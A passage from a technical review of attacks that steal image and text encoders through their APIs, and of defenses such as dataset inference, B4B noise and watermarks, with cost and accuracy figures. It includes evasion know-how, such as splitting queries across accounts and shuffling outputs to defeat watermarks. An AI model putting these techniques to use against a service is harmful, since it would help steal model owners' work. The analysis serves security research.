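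An encoder has no classes and therefore no decision boundaries, so Dziedzic and colleagues looked instead at the loss computed through the projection head, which should be lower for training images. They found no signal in four tests on self-supervised encoders. The p-values ranged from 0.79 to 1.0, where a finding of theft would need a value below 0.05, and the small differences were all in the wrong direction. They suggest that encoders overfit less than classifiers because they are trained with heavier augmentations.

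That explanation is plausible, but the team's results for classifiers were unstable too. Only five of nine tests on supervised models gave p-values below 0.05. For ImageNet classifiers, two tests with 64 queries gave p-values of about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, one with 128 gave 0.02, and two with 256 gave 0.99 and 0.81. A real effect should become easier to detect with more data, so these results are a poor baseline for judging how much worse the method does on encoders. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) reports that the original version of the method is also prone to false accusations unless the owner reveals many private examples.

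The NeurIPS paper repaired the method by looking at how representations cluster. A neutral arbitrator splits the private training images into two parts and runs the first through the suspect encoder. The arbitrator then fits a Gaussian mixture to the resulting representations, describing them as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

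Each cloud has a weight π, a center μ and a spread Σ. The arbitrator computes the average log-likelihood for the second part of the training images and for test images from the same source. This measures how well new points fit the clouds. If the encoder derives from the private data, the training images should fit better. The arbitrator uses a t-test to check whether the difference is significant, and counts a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of theft.

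For an ImageNet victim, this gave p-values of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the victim itself, 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ for four stolen copies, and 0.075 and 0.54 for two independent encoders. Shuffling, padding or rescaling a copy's outputs didn't hide the theft, presumably because the arbitrator fits new clouds to each suspect, a protection the rotation test lacks.

The test sometimes only narrowly separated copies from innocent encoders. In the main results, the weakest signal from a copy had a p-value of 0.04, while one innocent encoder had a p-value of 0.075. With fewer queries, the test was often inconclusive. It missed copies of the ImageNet victim made with STL10 images at every number of queries up to 50,000. With CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰ at 10,000 queries but 0.09 at 30,000, so detection didn't improve steadily with more queries.

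The test also depends on the data being private. It detects any encoder derived from the owner's images, including one that a rival trained honestly on the same images. All six independent encoders in the experiments were trained on data sets other than the owner's, so this problem did not arise. The test images must also closely match the training images. SVHN's standard training and test sets differ, so Dziedzic and colleagues had to merge and re-split them.

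An outside group, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), got much worse results with the repaired method. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* tests it on encoders trained directly on an owner's images, where the signal should be stronger than in stolen copies. The method produced no false positives, but it detected only 20% of the encoders trained on the owner's images in the CIFAR-10 tests and 30% in the tests on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. On ten encoders trained on ImageNet, its p-values ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. One of these, a SimSiam ResNet-50 of the same type as the NeurIPS team's ImageNet victim, had a p-value of 0.56.

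Different settings for the mixture might explain some of this conflict, and Xie and colleagues were promoting a rival test. Still, a p-value of 0.56 for an encoder that was trained on the data should worry an owner who planned to rely on the NeurIPS method in court. The rival test checks whether an encoder gives unusually similar outputs for altered versions of images it was trained on. It made no errors in Xie and colleagues' two main experiments, but it worked poorly on encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of images. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (2025) proposes a separate test for those encoders.

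### Charging for breadth

In their conclusion, Dziedzic and colleagues called reactive methods such as watermarking the most promising defenses. After the NeurIPS paper, Dziedzic and Papernot wrote a blog post calling for active defenses that make theft harder without harming customers. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), a team led by Dziedzic, thought reactive defenses "intervene too late", since the thief already has the encoder by the time anyone detects the theft. They proposed an active defense in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*.

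B4B addresses the problem that made query detection and proof-of-work fail, which is that an encoder has no normal query. It is based on the idea that customers, whatever they send, tend to receive representations from only a small region of the space of possible outputs. Someone classifying house numbers stays within one such region, while a thief who wants a general-purpose encoder needs representations from all over the space.

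The API sorts each user's representations into 4,096 buckets, using a hashing method that tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. It tracks the fraction of buckets the user has filled, *c*, and adds zero-mean noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma(c) = \lambda\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{c/\beta} - 1\right]$$

The team set λ to 10⁻⁶, α to 1 and β to 0.8. With these values, the noise level σ is about 0.0002 for a user who has filled 30% of the buckets, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. In the team's tests, customers' tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet queries filled about 80% after 100,000. Accuracy fell to chance when σ was roughly 0.5.

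A thief could spread the queries over several accounts to keep each one's coverage low. B4B therefore transforms the representations differently for each account, for example by shuffling or linearly mixing their numbers. A customer's classifier loses little accuracy because all the vectors it learns from are transformed in the same way. The thief, however, has to send some of the same images from different accounts to learn how to convert one account's representations into another's.

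The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet. LAION is a large collection of images from the web.

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The whole task | 90.41% | 90.24% |
| Thief, one account | 50,000 from ImageNet | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Thief, one account | 100,000 from ImageNet | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Thief, one account | 100,000 from LAION | 64.9% | 41.0% |
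| Thief, two accounts | 50,000 each from ImageNet | – | 39.6% |
| Thief, six accounts | About 16,700 each from ImageNet | – | 26.6% |

This is a far better tradeoff than adding the same noise for every user. When Dubiński and colleagues tried that, noise with a σ of 0.1 lowered accuracy by less than one point for both customers and thieves, and a σ of 10 lowered it by 15 to more than 40 points for both.

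The defense is weaker than the drop to 12.0% suggests, even though guessing would give 10%. A thief who trained on only the first 50,000 of the 100,000 answers would have a copy scoring about 36%. Stopping sooner might work even better, because the noise stays small until coverage is high. The defense was also less effective on Fashion-MNIST, where the copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries still scored 69.6%, down from 89.0%. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *BESA* that rounding, truncation and added noise give encoders only weak protection, though their experiments didn't include B4B.

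The customers in these experiments all had narrow tasks, such as sorting clothes or reading digits. A company that indexes a varied photo archive would fill buckets much as a thief does, and would receive the same noise. An owner can allow broader use by raising β, but this also gives thieves more clean answers. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that setting such limits is hard to automate, and tuned B4B for only two encoder families, SimSiam and DINO.

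## How other researchers received and tested the paper

Three other papers on stealing encoders appeared as preprints in January 2022, four months before the ICML paper. Liu and colleagues presented an attack, StolenEncoder, and Sha and colleagues presented another, Cont-Steal. In *SSLGuard*, Cong, He and Zhang (2022) tested a simpler attack and proposed a watermark against it. Dziedzic and colleagues cite none of the three. Papers for a July conference are due months ahead, so the teams probably worked at the same time without knowing of each other. However, He and Zhang contributed to both Cont-Steal and SSLGuard.

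In their January papers, Liu and colleagues claimed the first attack on self-supervised encoders, Sha and colleagues the first assessment of the risk to image encoders, and Cong and colleagues the first watermark for encoders. Sha and colleagues described other work as parallel or later, while Cong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied how to steal encoders. Liu and colleagues called the attack in SSLGuard, Cong and colleagues' paper, concurrent work and a special case of their own. The ICML paper was not the first to publish an attack, but it examined a wider range of defenses than any of these papers.

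Liu and colleagues also attacked a paid service, which the ICML team had not done. They sent 5,000 images to Clarifai, which charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries for image representations, so the queries cost $16. On four tasks, their copy scored no more than three points below the original. On traffic signs, which they considered the hardest task, it scored 58.2% against the original's 61.0%. Training and testing the classifiers for those tasks through the paid API had cost them $931.60.

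The StolenEncoder experiments include a control missing from the ICML paper, a local encoder trained without the victim's outputs. Liu and colleagues used 2,500 ImageNet images to train this encoder with SimCLR and to train a stolen copy on the outputs of a victim trained on CIFAR-10. The local encoder scored 71.4% on traffic signs and the stolen copy 79.2%. With 1,500 images, the gap widened from 7.8 points to 11.3. The victim's outputs therefore helped more when the attacker had fewer images. The benefit might be smaller in the ICML attacks, which used up to 250,000 images. The local encoder may also have been a smaller network than the copy, which would exaggerate the benefit of stealing.

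The attack method mattered even more. When Liu and colleagues trained a copy to match the victim's outputs without using altered images, it scored 51.5%, about 20 points below the encoder they had trained without querying the victim.

### Do representations leak more than labels?

Sha and colleagues independently supported the ICML paper's central idea. They attacked a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 through its representations, then attacked a classifier built on that encoder through the classifier's labels. They measured agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the victim predict the same class. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, agreement was 78.5% when stealing from representations and 71.2% when stealing from labels. With house-number images, it was 50.7% and 19.2%. Stealing from representations also worked better in every other combination of encoder and query images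 in their main comparison.

As in the ICML paper's comparison, the smaller gap is the better evidence. An attacker who steals representations trains a final layer on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images before the test, so part of the 31.5-point gap probably comes from those labels rather than from information the victim model leaked.

Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of leakage by testing a defense that keeps only the *k* largest of an encoder's 512 numbers in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The table gives accuracy on traffic signs for a victim trained on CIFAR-10.

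| Numbers kept | Customer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 56.6% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 21.1% |

As the ICML team supposed, an encoder is harder to steal when the API's answers reveal less. But most of the numbers in those answers added little. The thief's score fell by less than one point when the API withheld four-fifths of them, then by another 17 points when it cut the remaining 100 to 10. The numbers' precision also added little, since the thief still scored 77.1% when the API rounded every number to one decimal place.

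### Where the $72 figure comes from

On their blog, Dziedzic and Papernot quote training and theft costs from Cong and colleagues, who give them as $5,713.92 and $72.49, respectively. These figures therefore don't measure the cost of the ICML attacks.

The larger figure is the estimated cost of training with BYOL, another self-supervised method, on 32 graphics processors for 72 hours. The smaller one consists of $50 for 50,000 queries and $22.49 for computation. Cong and colleagues took their query fee, $1 per 1,000, from Amazon's image-recognition service. At Clarifai's fee, the queries would have cost $160 and the total about $182.

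BYOL was also the most favorable of their three examples, costing 79 times as much to train as to steal. A SimCLR encoder cost 26 times as much to train ($1,920) as to steal ($74.50). The $72.49 figure was for a ResNet-101, a larger network than the victim.

How closely the copy matched the victim depended on the task, although Cong and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly. A ResNet-50 copy of the BYOL encoder scored 94.6% on STL10, compared with the victim's 94.8%, but its 76.9% on CIFAR-10 was nearly nine points below the victim's score. The queries were STL10 images, which STL10's makers had taken from ImageNet, the victim's training set. Stealing the encoder was still much cheaper than training it, by these estimates.

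### Which loss works best

Sha and colleagues tested the ICML paper's InfoNCE attack, and their results support the ICML team's preference for contrastive losses. With STL10 images as queries, the attack produced a copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder that reached 79.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.0% for a copy trained with MSE. Cont-Steal, which also pushes apart the copy's own outputs for different images, reached 82.8%.

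Other comparisons disagree about the best loss. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) made one in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, which presented an attack called RDA. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) made another in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, in which they stole text encoders. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Distance between vectors | Cosine similarity | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
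| Liu and colleagues, traffic signs | 79.4% | 61.1% | – |
| Sha and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | – | 79.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, average of seven tasks | 61.0% | 72.5% | 69.4% |
| Tamber and colleagues, search quality | – | 52.1 | 47.1 |

Cong and colleagues also found that cosine similarity beat distance in most settings, the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result. Some of this disagreement must come from how each team set up its experiments. Copies trained with KL divergence, a loss borrowed from work on classifiers, scored 20.3% on CIFAR-10 in Sha and colleagues' tests and 77.4% in Wu and colleagues', though the two teams used different query images. Tamber and colleagues got only 21.2 from the contrastive loss when they changed its temperature from 0.05 to 0.01. The ICML team was right that the loss matters, but its preference for contrastive losses doesn't hold in general.

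### Outside tests of the defenses

Dziedzic and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that prediction poisoning would be hard to adapt to encoders. Liu and colleagues built a poisoning defense for encoders. They assumed that the owner knew the thief's training settings, a large advantage that let the owner train an accurate stand-in for the thief's encoder and craft the poison against it.

They concluded that poisoning hurts a thief only by hurting customers as well. That was true for victim encoders trained on STL10 and on Food101, a set of food photographs. For CIFAR-10, however, one moderate strength of poisoning lowered the thief's accuracy from 79.4% to 71.1% while the customer's rose from 80.7% to 82.4%. Poisoning can therefore work for some encoders, at least when the owner can predict what the thief will do, which a real owner usually can't.

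Plain noise was again a poor defense. When Sha and colleagues added enough zero-mean noise to cut a Cont-Steal copy's accuracy on STL10 from 72.9% to 41.0%, the customer's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 9.8%. Watermarks designed without theft in mind also failed. Sha and colleagues gave an encoder a hidden response to a trigger pattern, which worked on 99.8% of triggered images in the victim but only 13.0% in the copy, compared with 9.5% in an unmarked encoder. Wu and colleagues got a similar result, with 99.9% in the victim and 17.0% in the copy. Neither team tested the ICML paper's rotation watermark.

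Cong and colleagues designed SSLGuard to survive theft. It relies on two random directions in a high-dimensional space being nearly always close to a right angle. The owner picks a secret vector of 256 numbers and trains the encoder, along with a small decoder, so that images carrying a trigger produce vectors pointing roughly the same way as the secret one. At the same time, the owner trains a practice copy of the encoder and adjusts the trigger until it works on that copy too. The owner declares a suspect encoder a copy if more than half of the triggered images produce decoded vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the secret vector.

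According to Cong and colleagues, the watermark survived theft, added noise, truncated outputs, pruning and fine-tuning. They don't list shuffling the output numbers among the attacks, but it would probably defeat the decoder, as it would the rotation test.

### How later work uses the paper

Later researchers have used the ICML paper more as a reference than as a baseline for new attacks. Wu and colleagues cite it for the idea that representations leak more information than labels, and for sorting defenses by whether they act before or after a theft. They also follow its choice of zero-mean noise when testing defenses. But they compare their own attack, RDA, with only three complete attacks, which are StolenEncoder, Cont-Steal and a basic MSE attack. The ICML attack appears only indirectly, through InfoNCE in their comparison of losses. Ren and colleagues also cite the paper.

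Wu and colleagues' results also show why the number of images can be a poor guide to the number of queries. They gave every attack the same 2,500 images and used a victim trained on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives the copy's accuracy as a share of the victim's, averaged over seven tasks.

| Attack | Images | Queries | Share of victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MSE attack | 2,500 | 2,500 | 64.0% |
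| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 2,500 | 82.1% |
| Cont-Steal | 2,500 | 250,000 | 88.5% |
| RDA | 2,500 | 2,500 | 89.8% |
| RDA | 2,500 | 25,000 | 93.7% |

Cont-Steal needs so many queries because it sends the victim a new version of every image in each of 100 training passes. The 2,500 images are 5% of the victim's training set, but the 250,000 queries are five times its size. RDA's better result took ten queries per image. Its attack on an ImageNet encoder used 40,000 images, or 3% of the 1.3 million in the training set, but made 400,000 queries, equal to about 31% of that total. The attack is therefore far below the ICML paper's one-fifth when measured in images but well above it when measured in queries.

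The distinction can determine whether stealing an encoder saves money. Sha and colleagues estimate that stealing a small CIFAR-10 encoder costs $11.83, while training one costs $58.68. The cost of stealing includes $10 for 10,000 queries at their assumed price. If those queries cover only one pass through the images, 100 passes would cost $1,000, and training an encoder would be cheaper.

Querying new images also helps more than repeating queries on old ones, so an attacker with few suitable images can't fully make up for the shortage by paying for more queries. With a budget of 2,500 queries, RDA scored 76.4% when it queried 2,500 images once each, but only 65.4% when it queried 500 images five times each.

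Recent surveys treat encoder theft as part of a larger subject. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts attacks that copy what a model does by whether the attacker has suitable data or must generate it. The ICML attacks belong to the first group. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) identify the trade-off between a model's usefulness and its security as the critical problem for defenses. Most defenses for encoders have failed on this trade-off. Researchers have also applied the basic method beyond images. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* trains copies of graph encoders on the embeddings the originals return, including under a fixed limit on queries.

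In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of training models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. That dispute concerns generated text, which the ICML team did not test, but *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) groups attacks on language models with earlier model stealing.

### Text encoders and live services

In a 2023 workshop paper, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues extended the ICML paper's claim to sentence encoders, which they stole with up to 40 times fewer queries than the encoders had training examples.

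Tamber and colleagues raised three objections to that paper. Its victim models specialized in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), whereas companies mainly sell embeddings for search. The benchmark was old and fairly easy. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture and training data, which an outsider attacking a commercial service usually doesn't. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes this last assumption more mildly, as the assumption that an API might reveal the type of model and possibly its training data. The objection is fair under either description, because starting from the right type of model makes the attack easier.

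Tamber and colleagues then attacked two live services, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They trained BERT models to reproduce the vectors that the services returned for passages and search queries from MS MARCO, a public collection drawn from Bing. The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training the larger copy took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300 in total.

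They tested the copies on BEIR, a benchmark of search tasks on subjects such as medicine, finance and news. The scores below are out of 100 and measure the quality and order of the top ten results.

| What encodes the text | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| The original service | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| Copy for queries, original for documents | 47.4 | 51.9 |
| Copy for both | 46.7 | 47.1 |

A copy doing all the encoding kept about 89% of the original's average score, but there were large losses on some tests. On FEVER, which involves finding evidence for factual claims, the copy of Cohere's model scored 70.7 against the original's 89.0. On two test sets built from MS MARCO itself, the same copy averaged 71.8, slightly above the original's 71.1.

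Knowing about the victim model still seems to have helped. Cohere's model was easier to copy. Tamber and colleagues suspect that it too began as a BERT model, partly because Cohere published a BERT-style tokenizer, which splits text into word fragments. Cohere had also released its vectors for MS MARCO and BEIR, so a thief could have trained on those for free. Tamber and colleagues advise companies to build their encoders from starting models that outsiders can't guess.

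This is good evidence for the ICML paper's broader warning that outsiders can copy a valuable commercial encoder cheaply, but it doesn't confirm the claim that theft takes far fewer queries than the victim had training examples. The full attacks used about 8.7 million pairs of texts and vectors. Tamber and colleagues didn't know how much data OpenAI or Cohere had trained on, so they couldn't calculate a ratio of queries to training examples to compare with the ICML paper's one-fifth. Smaller attacks did worse. With 100,000 pairs, a smaller BERT copy of OpenAI's model averaged 59.4 on the MS MARCO tests, where the original averaged 71.7.

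The experiment also does not show that a thief needed the API to get a good search model. Tamber and colleagues mention that another group had trained a model from the smaller version of BERT that scored 55.1 on the retrieval part of MTEB, a standard embedding benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's. Someone starting from scratch might do better with a model like that than with a stolen copy. The copy's advantage is that it can search documents that the original service has already encoded, as the copy of Cohere's model did with a loss of only 0.9 points.
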